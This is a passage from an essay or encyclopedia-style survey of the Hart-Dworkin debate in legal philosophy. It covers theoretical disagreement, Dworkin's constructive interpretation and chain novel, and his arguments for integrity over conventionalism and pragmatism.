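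In an early response, Dworkin said that Raz inferred discretion from the fact that judges disagree about principles. Endicott finds no trace of that argument in Raz's work. Dworkin had a better reply in *Justice in Robes* (2006), where he treated the label "law" as relatively unimportant. A judge may need arithmetic to calculate what a debtor owes with interest, but it would be odd to call the rules of arithmetic legal rules. Moral principles could likewise help make it true that someone has a legal right, whether or not we count them as part of the law. This reply gives up the claim that every standard binding on judges is part of the law, but Dworkin does not need that claim to argue that morality is among the grounds of law.

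Dworkin also objected that discretion is unfair, because a judge who makes new law applies it to people who have already acted. Hart replied in the postscript that the law is unsettled in a hard case, so neither side has a clear rule on which to base its expectations. According to the notes from Pomona College, people trying to obey the law can be as unsure how a judge will weigh principles as they are about what new rule she will make. Endicott (2007) argues in *Adjudication and the Law* that imposing a new liability retrospectively can be compatible with justice and the rule of law. These are good answers to the charge of unfairness, but showing that it is fair to make the manufacturer pay now does not show that the manufacturer was liable all along.

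### Can the rule of recognition refer to morality?

According to Shapiro, most positivists have rejected Dworkin's description of their view. They hold that a rule of recognition may include moral tests, provided the rule itself exists because officials practice it. Shapiro calls this inclusive legal positivism. Hart endorsed it in the postscript, and had already allowed in the original book that tests of validity might refer to moral values. Exclusive positivists such as Raz say the tests of valid law must always refer to social sources. Shapiro argues that law guides people by settling moral and political questions, which it could not do if people had to reopen them to find out what the law is.

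Dworkin raised a difficulty for the inclusive view in *Social Rules and Legal Theory* (1972). Suppose the men in a congregation take off their hats in church and regard this as a duty, but the members disagree about whether parents must take off a baby boy's bonnet. On Hart's account, a social rule consists in what people do and accept. Dworkin inferred that there is no social rule about babies, rather than an uncertain one. Judges often disagree about which principles they must apply, so by the same reasoning no social rule can determine which principles those are.

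The American philosopher Jules Coleman answered that people can agree on a rule and disagree about how to apply it. All judges might accept a rule requiring them to decide hard cases by moral principles, and then disagree about what morality requires. Hart says much the same in the postscript. This answer saves the rule of recognition, but a rule requiring only that judges decide as morality demands gives them little shared guidance, and nearly any disagreement between them could count as a disagreement about how to apply it.

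Endicott explains in more detail how a practice can require more than people agree on. He thinks a group has a social rule when its members use a regularity in their behavior as a reason for acting. Workers who stop when the five o'clock bell rings have such a rule if each treats the general practice as a reason to stop, but not if each is only trying to catch a train that leaves soon afterwards. In the church example, grown men regularly remove their hats. Whether this practice gives parents a reason to remove a baby's bonnet depends on whether babies are sufficiently like grown men. Reasonable members of the congregation can disagree about that, and therefore about what their rule requires.

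Endicott applies this to *Riggs*. New York's judges had inherited equity from England, a practice that let them stop people from relying on certain legal rights when doing so would be unconscionable. Courts had not recently used this power to limit a statute, although lawyers had at various times said that courts could. Earl and Gray could have agreed on all these facts and still disagreed about whether the statute on wills was similar enough to the doctrines that equity already controlled. Their disagreement need not have been about history or about how to improve the law.

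Dworkin might reply that such an open-ended practice is not a rule of recognition because it gives judges no shared way to identify the law. Endicott answers that the law does not have to provide complete criteria for its own identification. No New York judge doubted that courts had equitable powers in some cases, or that they had none over the effect of statutes in most ordinary cases. This is enough to show that judges can share a rule while disagreeing about what it requires. But Endicott also accepts that working out what law officials have made often requires controversial, evaluative reasoning. Dworkin later rebuilt his objection around disagreement among lawyers about what makes something law.

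### The premise still in dispute

Shapiro concludes that Hart's followers weakened the challenge posed by Dworkin's 1967 article. Judges' duty to apply moral principles may exist only because a rule of recognition requires it. Hart's belief in judicial discretion also never depended on law consisting only of rules. He thought people cannot settle every case in advance, whatever kind of standard they lay down.

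The remaining dispute is whether the ultimate test of law is a social rule. In 1972 Dworkin proposed that a principle is part of the law if it figures in the soundest theory that justifies the system's explicit rules. Hart replied in the postscript that such a theory needs some settled law to start from, and that judges identify this law by criteria they all accept. Dworkin agreed that judges share a starting point but denied that a social rule explains it.

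Dworkin's reason was that people can agree without following a convention. Men who take off their hats in church do so partly because other men do. People who think lying is wrong usually don't base that view on others' agreement, and would not change their minds if lying became common. Hart accepted this distinction and classed the rule of recognition as a convention. On Dworkin's view, a judge may enforce statutes because she thinks democracy or fairness requires it. If her colleagues began to ignore statutes, she would say that they were neglecting a duty that still bound them.

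Stavropoulos doubts that Hart's defenders have been denying the claim Dworkin actually made. He reads Dworkin as claiming that moral principles explain why institutions' acts create legal rights at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dworkin disowned the view, often attributed to his early work, that law consists of rules with principles added. If moral principles have this more basic role, even the parking ordinance, whose validity nobody doubts, depends on them.

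## Disagreement about the grounds of law and constructive interpretation

Dworkin's 1967 article argued against positivism using cases in which judges cite moral principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he raised a new problem for positivists, based on cases in which judges disagree about what makes a statement of law true. If the law rests on tests that officials share, as Hart thought, it is hard to see how officials could disagree about those tests and still be arguing about what the law is.

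### The snail darter

Two lawyers might disagree about California's speed limit because one believes the bill setting it failed by a single vote. They agree that a majority vote would have made it law, and they can check the legislature's records to see who is right. Dworkin calls this an empirical disagreement. In a theoretical disagreement, the lawyers agree about everything in the records but disagree about the grounds of law. One might think that a statute requires whatever its words plainly mean, and the other that it requires whatever the legislators would have wanted if they had thought of the case.

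One of Dworkin's main examples is *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The Authority, a federal agency, had almost finished a dam costing about $100 million. The dam threatened the survival of the snail darter, a three-inch fish of no special scientific or economic interest, and conservation groups sued under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Authority replied that the Act did not cover the dam because Congress had authorized and funded it, and most of it had been built, before the Act passed.

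The Supreme Court stopped the dam. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, admitted that this would waste a great deal of public money, but he thought the text was clear and found no sign that Congress had intended an exception. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that a court should not read a statute to produce an absurd result unless Congress plainly wanted it. Congress exempted the dam from the Act in 1979.

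As Shapiro retells Dworkin's analysis, Burger and Powell agreed that the Act was valid, that stopping the dam was wasteful, and that Congress had never considered a case like this one. They disagreed about what the Act required. Burger would follow its plain words unless there was compelling evidence that Congress did not intend the absurd result, while Powell would depart from them unless there was compelling evidence that Congress did intend it.

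### The semantic sting

Dworkin directed these cases against what he called the plain-fact view. On this view, the law is only what institutions have decided in the past, and officials agree about which decisions count. He thought philosophers held the view because of a mistake about language, which he called the semantic sting. The mistake is to assume that people can disagree about something only if they share criteria for applying the word for it. His argument against this assumption goes as follows:

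- If lawyers share criteria for using the word "law", they can disagree about whether something meets the criteria, but not about what the criteria are.
- If they use different criteria, they are talking past each other, like two people arguing about banks when one means riverbanks.
- Lawyers do disagree about the grounds of law, and they are not talking past each other.
- So lawyers can share the concept of law without sharing criteria for it.

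Dworkin concluded that law is an interpretive concept. People share such a concept by taking part in a practice and defending competing accounts of what that practice requires.

A defender of shared criteria could say that lawyers agree about the standard cases and differ only at the edges, as people might over whether a palace is a house. But it matters little whether we call a palace a house, and the people arguing could agree to use the word either way. Dworkin compared the legal cases to a dispute over whether photography is an art, in which the two sides may disagree about what makes anything art, including painting. Similarly, Burger's view of statutes would apply to every statute, even if it changed the result in only a few cases.

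The argument does less damage to positivism than Dworkin thought. *Dworkin's Fallacy* (2003) argues that a theory of how the word "law" gets its meaning is not a theory of law. Hart's rule of recognition is a claim about what officials do and accept, so he needs no theory of the word's meaning. Shapiro therefore separates the semantic sting from the objection based on theoretical disagreement. Ryu and Sewell's *The Hart-Dworkin Debate* (2025) likewise considers semantic and non-semantic versions of the objection.

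The non-semantic version is more troubling for Hart because, when judges disagree about the grounds of law, there seems to be no shared practice that could make either side right. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Dworkin's argument against the plain-fact view is sound. A positivist who gives up that view still has to explain what Burger and Powell were disagreeing about.

### Leiter's reply

In *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (Leiter, 2009), Brian Leiter accepts that positivism cannot take these disputes at face value, but argues that it does not need to because it has two good explanations for them. The judges may be disingenuous, consciously or not, presenting a proposal to change the law as a report of what it already is. Or they may honestly but mistakenly believe there is a fact about which method of interpretation the law requires, when there is no such fact because officials have not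 converged on a method.

Leiter also argues that such disputes are too rare to test a theory of law by. Most people who consult a lawyer never sue, most suits settle, and most judgments go unappealed. In 2007, American federal courts disposed of 236,256 cases, only 9,858 of them at trial. He thinks so many disputes end early because lawyers usually agree about the law, which positivism explains by the criteria that officials share. Trouble explaining the rare disputes is therefore not enough reason to abandon positivism, just as physicists kept the theory of gravity when they had trouble reconciling it with the expansion of the universe.

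One could reply that lawyers who agree about results may disagree about the grounds. Plain meaning and legislative intention usually support the same result, so a lawyer who follows one will rarely notice that her colleague follows the other. Leiter sees no evidence that judges hold such theories consistently. He cites Daniel Farber's study of Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two federal judges with sharply opposed theories of interpretation. They dissented from each other's opinions slightly less often than was typical on their court. This suggests their theories had little effect on outcomes. But it also shows that two judges can agree on nearly every result while openly disagreeing about how to read statutes, so agreement about results is weak evidence of agreement about grounds.

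Leiter's reading of the cases is more damaging to Dworkin. He argues that Burger and Powell both accepted that Congress's intention controlled, and disagreed only about the evidence for it. Burger reviewed earlier endangered species laws and noted that Congress had dropped language qualifying federal agencies' duties. Powell wrote that the Court would have to enforce even an absurd result if the Act and its history made clear that Congress intended it. Leiter is right that much of the dispute was about evidence. But Burger and Powell also made opposite presumptions about what to do when the evidence was not compelling, and no fact about what Congress did in 1973 settles which presumption is correct, so they still had a theoretical disagreement, although a narrower one than Dworkin described.

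Leiter's account of *Riggs* draws on historical work by Kim Lane Scheppele. Courts had once used the fiction of "civil death", which treated a person convicted of a serious crime as legally dead, to deal with murderous heirs. In *Avery v. Everett* (1888), the New York Court of Appeals held that a convict kept his property despite this fiction, with Judge Earl dissenting. Leiter infers that Earl, having lost that argument, needed a new way to reach the result he wanted in *Riggs* a year later.

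His evidence against Judge Gray, who read the wills statute literally in *Riggs*, is weaker. In another case on the same day, Gray wrote that legislative intention was "the great principle" of interpretation. But he added that courts should give words their ordinary sense unless this would produce mischief, absurdity or obscurity. His literal reading in *Riggs* was consistent with that rule if he did not think it absurd to let Elmer inherit.

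### Can positivism make sense of the dispute?

Dworkin raised two objections to the idea that judges only pretend to report the law. He asked why the public had not noticed the pretense, and why Burger would have chosen such a wasteful result if he had been free to improve the law. Shapiro finds both objections weak. The public may know too little about legal practice to notice, and Burger may have wanted to change how courts read statutes in general, so that judges could not ignore a text whenever they disliked its results.

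Shapiro nevertheless thinks positivists need a better answer. Legal scholars also argue about which method of interpretation the law requires, and they have less reason than judges to hide what they are doing. If the debate were incoherent, one would expect some of them to notice. Leiter answers that scholars often defend a method on moral or political grounds, without claiming that existing law requires it. This is true of some scholars, but it does not explain why others do make that claim.

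Shapiro sketches an answer that keeps the grounds of law in social facts. He proposes that the right method of interpretation is the one that best serves the purposes of the people who designed the legal system, whether or not those purposes are good. The designers' choices also show how far they trusted different officials. If they gave judges little discretion, for example, the best method may be one that is easy to apply and hard to abuse, such as following plain meaning. Lawyers can disagree about what the designers wanted, whom they trusted and which method follows, even if they all accept that these facts determine the right method.

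On this account, Burger and Powell could have had a real disagreement about American law without a moral one. But the American system has had many designers over more than two centuries, and they may not have agreed about much. Shapiro accepts that some disputes will then have no solution, but says a theory of law only has to explain why the disputes make sense. *Legal Philosophy in the Courtroom* (2018) objects that his answer covers disagreements about how to interpret a particular legal system, but not conceptual disagreements.

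David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell offer a different reply in "Dworkin's Interpretivism and the Pragmatics of Legal Disputes" (2013). They argue that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word, because they may be negotiating how to use it. Their example is a sports radio argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Both sides know what Secretariat did, but one uses "athlete" to cover horses and the other doesn't, and each thinks his usage is better for the purpose. If judges are doing the same with "law", they can disagree without sharing a concept of law. This undermines Dworkin's inference from genuine disagreement to a shared interpretive concept. Judges usually think they are reporting what a statute already requires, but Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often negotiate over words without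 realizing it.

Nicos Stavropoulos, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on interpretivism, thinks neither interpretivists nor their critics are likely to win by arguing over what judges are really doing. Critics will say that judges who seem to disagree about the grounds of law actually agree, while interpretivists will find hidden disagreement even where judges seem to agree. He thinks interpretivism requires only that disagreement about the grounds be possible. Even if every lawyer agreed that plain meaning controls, someone could still argue that they were all wrong without changing the subject.

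He relies on a more general point in philosophy. Tyler Burge imagined a man who knows which objects people call sofas but comes to suspect that they are religious artifacts, not furniture. The man is mistaken, but he is still thinking about sofas. Stavropoulos adds that unusual views about the grounds of law sometimes succeed. Lawyers had dismissed the argument that the United States Constitution limits the regulation of private firearms, but the Supreme Court accepted it in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008).

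This shows that the meaning of "law" does not by itself make positivism true. Positivism could still be true, since a positivist can agree that the question is open and hold that social practice answers it. To go further, an interpretivist has to say what would make one view of the grounds of law better than another.

### Courtesy

Dworkin introduces his answer with an imaginary community in which peasants must take off their hats to nobles. At first people follow this rule of courtesy without asking why. Then they begin to think that courtesy has some purpose, such as showing respect to those who deserve it, and that what it requires depends on this purpose. Some now argue that courtesy requires deference to the old and not to nobles, while others disagree. Each side claims to know what courtesy already requires, so neither is proposing to replace it.

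Dworkin divides this kind of reasoning into three stages:

- At the preinterpretive stage, people identify the rules and examples that they tentatively take to belong to the practice, such as the rule about hats. They need a good deal of agreement here if they are to interpret the same practice.
- At the interpretive stage, they look for a general justification of those rules and examples. One candidate is that courtesy shows respect to people who deserve it.
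- At the postinterpretive stage, they revise their view of what the practice requires so that it better serves the justification. If noble birth does not make a person deserve respect, they may conclude that the rule about nobles was a mistake.

In what Dworkin calls constructive interpretation, the interpreter proposes a purpose for a practice, choosing the one that makes the practice the best example of its kind that it can be. This differs from working out what a speaker meant, because nobody invented a practice such as courtesy, and the people who practice it have had many different thoughts about it.

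If law works like this, judges who disagree about the grounds of law may be disagreeing about the purpose of a legal practice. If the purpose of giving effect to statutes is to ensure that people have fair notice of their duties, that favors the ordinary meaning of the words, since these are what people can read. If the purpose is to let an elected assembly decide what the law will be, the assembly's intentions may matter more. Burger could appeal to fair notice, though it seems less important when the duties are those of a federal agency. He could also argue that an assembly has more control over the law if courts take its words as they stand. These moral arguments are also arguments about what the Endangered Species Act required in 1978.

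### The chain novel

Judges must also take account of what earlier officials have done. Dworkin compared them to novelists who write a book together, one chapter each. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) explains that if the earlier authors have begun a romance, the next one cannot turn it into science fiction without badly distorting their work. But the existing chapters do not fully determine hers. She has to find a reading that fits them and write a chapter that makes the whole novel as good as it can be.

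In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin imagines an author who has to continue a novel that so far consists of most of *A Christmas Carol*. She might see Scrooge as evil by nature, or as a good man corrupted by a society obsessed with money. If she receives only the opening pages, both readings may fit. Once Scrooge has repented and sent a turkey to the Cratchits, it is hard to maintain that he is evil by nature. If both readings fit the text she has, she should choose the one that makes the better novel.

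Dworkin's two tests of an interpretation are fit and justification. In Shapiro's formulation, a purpose fits a practice to the extent that it recommends that the practice exist and have the features it has, and justifies the practice to the extent that the purpose is worth pursuing. In law, a principle fits past decisions if it would have supported most of them, and justifies them if it is morally sound. *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?* (Fortson 2021) states that a judge's decision must cohere with earlier decisions, and that where several possible decisions do, she must choose the best one.

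This description treats fit as a threshold. A judge rules out principles that fit too few decisions, then compares the rest only on their moral merit. Alternatively, she could weigh fit against merit, and might then choose a morally excellent principle even though it fits fewer decisions than its rivals.

### Ten decisions and three principles

An invented example shows that these two methods can give different results. Suppose a state's highest court has decided ten claims by people who hurt themselves on property that the owner had carelessly left in bad repair. Four were customers, and they all won. Four were guests, of whom three lost and one won. The other two were trespassers who regularly crossed the land, as the owners knew, and both of them lost. In an eleventh case, a dinner guest falls through a rotten stair. Her lawyer and the owner's lawyer propose three principles between them:

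- *Customers*: owners must take care only for the safety of people who come to do business with them.
- *Invited visitors*: owners must take care for anyone they invite, including guests.
- *Expected visitors*: owners must take care for anyone they can expect to be there, including trespassers they know about.

The customers principle matches every decision except the one in which a guest won, so it scores 9 out of 10 for fit. The invited visitors principle matches all but the three in which guests lost, so it scores 7. The expected visitors principle fails to match those three and the two in which trespassers lost, so it scores 5. Suppose the judge thinks the expected visitors principle is morally the best and the customers principle the worst, and gives the three principles the merit scores in the table.

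| Principle | Fit | Merit | Fit + merit | 2 × fit + merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 9 | 4 | 13 | 22 |
| Invited visitors | 7 | 6 | 13 | 20 |
| Expected visitors | 5 | 9 | 14 | 19 |

If the judge sets a threshold of 7 for fit, she rules out the principle about expected visitors and chooses the one about invited visitors, which has more merit than the customers principle, so the dinner guest wins. If she instead adds fit and merit, the principle about expected visitors scores highest. The guest still wins, but a trespasser may now win the next case. If she gives fit twice as much weight as merit, the customers principle scores highest and the guest loses.

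The result is at least as sensitive to the threshold as to the weights. Raising the threshold to 8 leaves only the customers principle, and lowering it to 5 lets in the principle about expected visitors, which then wins on merit. The judge cannot work out from the ten decisions where to set the threshold or how much weight fit should have.

Dworkin did not think judges should count decisions in this way. Some decisions matter more than others, and a principle may match many of them but conflict with something more basic in the law. A contrived principle can also match every decision. For example, a principle that protects customers, plus guests who share a name with the one guest who won, matches all ten. The encyclopedia reports Mark Greenberg's argument that merely formal consistency with past practice is no constraint at all. To reject the principle about names, a judge has to say that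 a guest's name is no reason to treat her differently, which is already a moral judgment.

### Do texts constrain their readers?

The literary critic Stanley Fish doubted that fit could constrain anyone. In "Working on the Chain Gang" (1982), he argued that Dworkin was wrong to think later authors in the chain are less free than the first. The first author already has to work within the conventions of novel writing, and later authors have to decide what sort of story the earlier chapters tell before those chapters can constrain them.

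Dworkin claimed that one could not read an Agatha Christie mystery as a philosophical novel about death, because most of its sentences would be irrelevant to that theme. Fish replied that someone who read it that way would find the theme in every sentence. On his view, readers never have an uninterpreted text against which to check their readings, and only the reading habits they share with others in their profession or community constrain them.

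Dworkin accepted that fit is itself a matter of interpretation, but he argued that a reader's views about what makes a story coherent can be independent enough of her views about what makes a novel valuable for one to check the other. She may want to read a story as a critique of capitalism but have to admit that it doesn't work as one.

This seems right about the dinner guest's case. A judge who prefers to protect everyone might argue that the three guests who lost had failed to prove that the owners were careless. The court's records may support that reading. But if they show that the court found the owners careless and ruled against the guests anyway, her preference for another principle does not change what the court did. Fish can say that reading the records also takes interpretation, but the judge can still find that they contradict her argument.

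### Combining fit and justification

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz and the natural law theorist John Finnis both criticized the idea that, once several principles pass the threshold of fit, a judge has to choose among them on merit alone. If she instead trades fit against merit, she needs a way to compare them. Finnis compared this to being asked for the novel that is both shortest and most romantic. If one novel is shorter and another more romantic, the request doesn't determine which to choose.

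Dworkin protested that the division between fit and justification is only a heuristic for organizing a single judgment. *Law's Empire* uses both methods from the example. A judge's convictions about fit give her a rough threshold, but failures of fit can still count against a principle that passes it. Dworkin thought they count because a community that decides like cases differently is morally worse for it, so fit and justification both bear on how good an interpretation makes the legal record look.

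This reply helps answer the objection that fit and merit have nothing in common. If fit matters for a moral reason, weighing it against merit is like weighing fairness against generosity, which people do without a formula. But the judge in the example still has to say how unfair it would be to let this guest win when three others lost. Whether she may sometimes find no answer is part of the debate over the right answer thesis.

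### Hybrid and pure interpretivism

The encyclopedia traces the difficulty to a view of interpretation it calls hybrid interpretivism. On this view, institutions make rules by announcing them, as positivists say. Judges then compare the rules with moral principles, reject or change some, and add others to fill the gaps, and the result is the law. A hybrid interpretivist would say that New York's legislature made a rule under which Elmer inherited, and that the principle against profiting from one's own wrong then changed it.

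A judge who works like this has two aims, to keep to the announced rules and to improve them. Because these aims can conflict, she needs a threshold or a rate of exchange between them. The encyclopedia compares the process to cooking the books so that they meet an ideal they would otherwise fall short of. It also notes that a positivist could reply that the announced rules are the law and the rest is advice to judges about hard cases. Raz, who attributes the hybrid view to Dworkin, doubts that this would be good advice. If an old rule is not very good, it is unclear why judges should extend it to cases it does not cover.

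Pure interpretivism begins with facts about what people in institutions did and thought, rather than with rules. Such facts include that legislators voted for a text or that a court ordered someone to pay. Moral principles determine which of these facts affect people's legal rights, and how. For example, a council's vote for a parking ordinance creates a duty because some principle, perhaps about democracy or fair notice, gives the vote that effect.

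The encyclopedia illustrates this with an imaginary case in which a court orders Doe to compensate Roe for damage he caused. Suppose Doe's carelessness justified the order. Because government should treat like cases alike, others who carelessly cause damage now have to pay too. This could hold even if the court gave a different reason, since a later judge looks for what made the order right. If no principle can justify a past decision together with the rest, that decision is a mistake, and the judge may set it aside.

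The judge in the dinner guest's case would then ask what the ten decisions, taken together, morally require of the owner now, without scoring fit separately. Perhaps the three guests lost for no good reason, and those decisions should not count. Or perhaps owners relied on those decisions when they decided not to repair their stairs or buy insurance, and it would be unfair to make this owner pay.

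According to the encyclopedia, the judge on this view uses morality to find out what difference history made, so there is no trade-off between the two. In practice she still has to weigh the reasons for following past decisions against the reasons for departing from them, but these are all moral reasons, and she does not have to combine a moral standard with a non-moral one.

Dworkin's text can be read either way. He refused to treat law as rules plus principles, which counts against the hybrid view. But he also described judges as testing principles for fit with settled materials, so it is easy to see why Raz attributed that view to him. The pure version fits better with the claim that moral principles explain why institutions can change our rights at all, and it avoids the problem of combining two scales. However, it requires a good moral reason to treat past decisions as relevant, including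 decisions that a judge would not have made herself. Dworkin proposed integrity as that reason.

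## Conventionalism, legal pragmatism and integrity

In *Law's Empire*, Dworkin presented integrity as one of three answers to the question of why the justification for state force has to refer to past political decisions, such as statutes and precedents. When a court orders someone to pay damages, for example, lawyers expect it to show that the order follows from such decisions, not just that it would do some good. Waldron (2019), in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity*, distinguishes this question from the general one of what justifies coercion.

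A conventionalist thinks courts should follow past decisions so that people know in advance when the state will use force against them. A pragmatist thinks past decisions have no weight of their own, but that following them is often useful. Dworkin argued that a government must act on the same principles toward everyone, so the principles behind its earlier decisions also apply to people who come to court later.

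### Conventionalism

A conventionalist starts from accepted conventions about who makes law and how, much like those in Hart's rule of recognition. A judge must enforce whatever these conventions identify as law, even if she dislikes it. If the conventions don't settle a case, she has to make a new rule.

Dworkin distinguished strict from soft conventionalism. A strict conventionalist counts as law only what nearly everyone who accepts the conventions agrees they require. In the invented case of the dinner guest who fell through a rotten stair, lawyers would agree that injured customers can recover from a careless owner, but they would disagree about guests, because three had lost their cases and one had won. The strict conventionalist concludes that this guest has no legal right to compensation and the owner has no legal right to refuse it.

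A soft conventionalist also counts as law whatever follows from the best interpretation of the conventions, even if lawyers disagree about which interpretation is best. Judges agree that they must follow precedent, and the best interpretation of that duty might give the guest a right to recover. Dworkin thought this version gave up the point of conventionalism, because a right that depends on a disputed interpretation gives the owner little warning. He regarded soft conventionalism as an undeveloped form of his own theory.

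Conventionalism resembles positivism, which explains law by the fact that officials accept certain conventions, but it adds a moral reason, such as fair warning, for letting those conventions determine people's legal rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes conventionalism as an interpretive view, and Lakin (2025), in *A Catholic View of Protestant Argument in Law*, calls it Dworkin's "moralised recasting of legal positivism". Hart said in his postscript that he did not think the purpose of law was to justify coercion, so an objection to conventionalism does not necessarily apply to his theory.

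Dworkin first objected that conventionalism does not fit how judges treat precedent. If the strict version were right, a judge would lose most of her interest in the earlier guest cases once she saw that lawyers disagreed about them. In practice, judges study a precedent most closely when its meaning is in dispute. A conventionalist can explain some of this, since a new rule has to work smoothly alongside the old ones. But judges also ask whether the reason for compensating customers applies equally to guests, even though the answer may not affect how smoothly the rules work.

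He also argued that protecting expectations does not require conventionalism. If avoiding surprise mattered most, the guest should lose, because no accepted rule clearly gave her a claim. Criminal courts come close to this policy when they refuse to convict anyone without a clear statute. But a conventionalist judge in a civil case may make a new rule and apply it to an owner who had no warning. Conventionalism must therefore rest on a balance between predictability and flexibility, and Dworkin thought a pragmatist could strike that balance better by following clear rules only where predictability is worth the loss of flexibility.

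*Why Conventionalism does not Collapse into Pragmatism* (1990) defends conventionalism against Dworkin's attack. A conventionalist can say that a rule is more useful to people if they know judges will not reconsider in each case whether predictability matters. An owner deciding how much insurance to buy, for example, would want to know this. This argument is a good reason to treat clear rules as binding, but it does not explain why judges care so much about unclear precedents.

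### Pragmatism

A legal pragmatist decides each case in whatever way is best for the future. Pragmatists may disagree about what is best. One might try to make people wealthier or happier, and another to make society more just. They agree that nobody has a right to a worse outcome merely because a legislature or a line of judges once said so.

A pragmatist judge still has reason to enforce statutes she dislikes. Westmoreland (1991), in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism*, explains that a judge who enforced only the statutes she approved of would undermine the stability that justice needs. She will therefore usually act "as if" people had legal rights. If a clear rule says that customers can recover, she will enforce it because people rely on it, even if she would have preferred another.

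Dworkin objected that this gives a pragmatist judge no reason to act as if people had rights when past decisions are unclear, since nobody can rely on them with much confidence. She might still pretend to find the true meaning of the guest cases to keep the public's trust, but Dworkin doubted that the public would be outraged if a court openly limited a precedent to its own facts. Judges nevertheless keep trying to work out what unclear statutes and precedents require. Dworkin concluded that pragmatism fits legal practice badly, but he found it attractive enough that he thought he also needed a moral argument against it.

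Judge Richard Posner defended judicial pragmatism in "Pragmatic Adjudication" (1996). He accepted that a pragmatist judge tries to do what is best for the present and the future, and feels no duty to be consistent in principle with what other officials did in the past. But he thought she had good reasons to read old cases carefully, because earlier judges may have known something useful about the problem and people may have relied on their decisions. Posner also doubted that moral philosophy could help judges with disputed moral questions, which makes the search for principles behind old cases look less promising.

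This answers part of Dworkin's objection, because a judge can learn from a precedent even when its meaning is unclear. It is a weaker answer when she is convinced that the precedent was a mistake and nobody relied on it. Most judges would still think they had to justify departing from it. Their sense of duty is evidence against pragmatism as a description of what they do, but it does not show that they have such a duty.

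### What integrity requires

Dworkin argued that they do have one, and that integrity explains it. He distinguished integrity from three other political virtues:

- Justice concerns outcomes. A decision is unjust if it denies someone a resource, liberty or opportunity to which the best theory of justice entitles them.
- Fairness, in Dworkin's special sense, concerns political power. It requires that people have roughly equal influence over what their legislature decides.
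- Procedural due process concerns how officials find out whether someone has broken the law or owes compensation, for example through rules of evidence at a trial.
- Integrity requires government to act on one coherent set of principles, even when citizens disagree about which principles are right.

A fair legislature can still enact an unjust law if most people want it. It can also act on coherent but mistaken principles. Dworkin thought integrity could require a judge to extend a principle she considered less than perfectly just, although justice might outweigh integrity in a particular case.

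Dworkin borrowed the name "integrity" from personal morality. We may admire someone who sticks to her principles even if we reject them, and he thought we could ask a state to stick to its principles too. Waldron finds the comparison suggestive but not much help in explaining why integrity matters in politics.

In *Foolish Consistency*, Peters traces the idea to Dworkin's 1975 essay "Hard Cases", where Dworkin said a precedent has "gravitational force" because it is fair to treat like cases alike. If the state has made a shopkeeper pay an injured customer, it needs a good reason to refuse the same help to an injured guest. Peters thinks by 1986 Dworkin cared less about whether people received equal benefits than about whether the government's decisions rested on consistent principles.

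### Checkerboard statutes

Dworkin's main argument that integrity is a separate virtue uses what he called checkerboard statutes. Suppose half of a country thinks abortion is gravely wrong, and the other half thinks it is gravely wrong to forbid it. The legislature compromises by allowing abortion only for women born in even years.

This compromise seems fair in Dworkin's sense, because each half of the country gets half of what it wants. It may also produce less injustice than the outcome each side fears. If 1,000 women want abortions and half of them were born in even years, someone who opposes a ban will count 1,000 injustices under a complete ban and 500 under the statute. Someone who thinks abortion is unjust will count 1,000 injustices if the law allows it for everyone and 500 under the statute. Both sides therefore have a reason to prefer the statute to losing outright, yet most people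 would reject it.

Dworkin considered two ways in which justice might explain this reaction. One is that the statute treats women unequally. He replied that if we could rescue only some of a tyrant's prisoners, justice would not require us to leave them all behind, even if luck decided whom we saved. The other is that legislators should not vote for what they believe is unjust. But he thought people would still object if a computer drafted the statute from opinion polls and no legislator had to vote for the compromise.

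Dworkin concluded that we object to checkerboard statutes because the state would have to endorse a principle to justify half of such a statute and reject the same principle to justify the other half. He compared integrity to Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from its effect on another planet's orbit before anyone had seen it.

Dworkin thought the original United States Constitution contained an actual checkerboard compromise, because it counted three-fifths of a state's slaves in allocating seats in Congress. He also asked whether letting each American state make its own abortion law would be consistent in principle with the rest of the constitutional scheme. As Lakin notes, he raised this question long before the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs*, which returned the issue to the states. A defender of state-by-state abortion law can appeal to a principle of local self-government,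 but no comparable principle supports distinguishing people by birth year.

### Are the statutes only arbitrary?

In *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, Marmor (2004) thinks there is a simpler explanation. A law needs a good reason to treat people differently, and a woman's date of birth is not a good reason to forbid her an abortion. Some arbitrary lines are acceptable, such as a voting age, which has to be set somewhere even though no deep reason favors one birthday over the next. But Marmor sees no reason to draw an arbitrary line about abortion.

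However, the legislature in Dworkin's example does have a reason, since it wants to divide the result between two halves of the country, and birth years do this about as well as any other method. Dworkin pointed out that people accept arbitrary divisions on matters of policy, such as a rule that forbids parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days. Marmor has to explain why sharing out the result is a good reason for the parking rule but not for the abortion statute. If he says that the state should not divide people in this way on a matter of principle, he comes close to Dworkin's view.

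Westmoreland argues that justice can explain what is wrong with the statute. Dworkin's argument assumes that justice tells us to minimize the number of injustices. On that view, the state should convict an innocent person if this would prevent more injustices than it caused. Most people who believe in individual rights, including Dworkin, reject this. They think the state must not wrong one woman to avoid wronging another, so they can condemn the statute without appealing to integrity.

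This objection weakens the claim that justice gives no reason to reject the statute. But if each side thinks the statute wrongs half of the women, it should consider a complete victory for its opponents even worse. Dworkin said he would often rank a checkerboard solution last. Even if he thought it wrong to hold manufacturers liable for accidents that were not their fault, he would rather the law held makers of both cars and washing machines liable than makers of only one. Respect for individual rights does not explain that preference.

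The preference is less common when the wrong is very serious. Someone who believes that abortion kills an innocent person may well prefer a law that prevents half of all abortions to one that prevents none. The example therefore gives integrity some support, but less than Dworkin needed if he wanted to show that nearly everyone already accepts it.

### From legislatures to courts

Peters also objects that Dworkin tests integrity on legislatures and then applies it to judges. A legislature can rewrite a whole area of law at once, but a court can change it only piece by piece. If a judge improves the rule about guests, the old rule about trespassers may remain for years because no trespasser has sued. Requiring her to keep the law coherent could prevent her from making any improvement.

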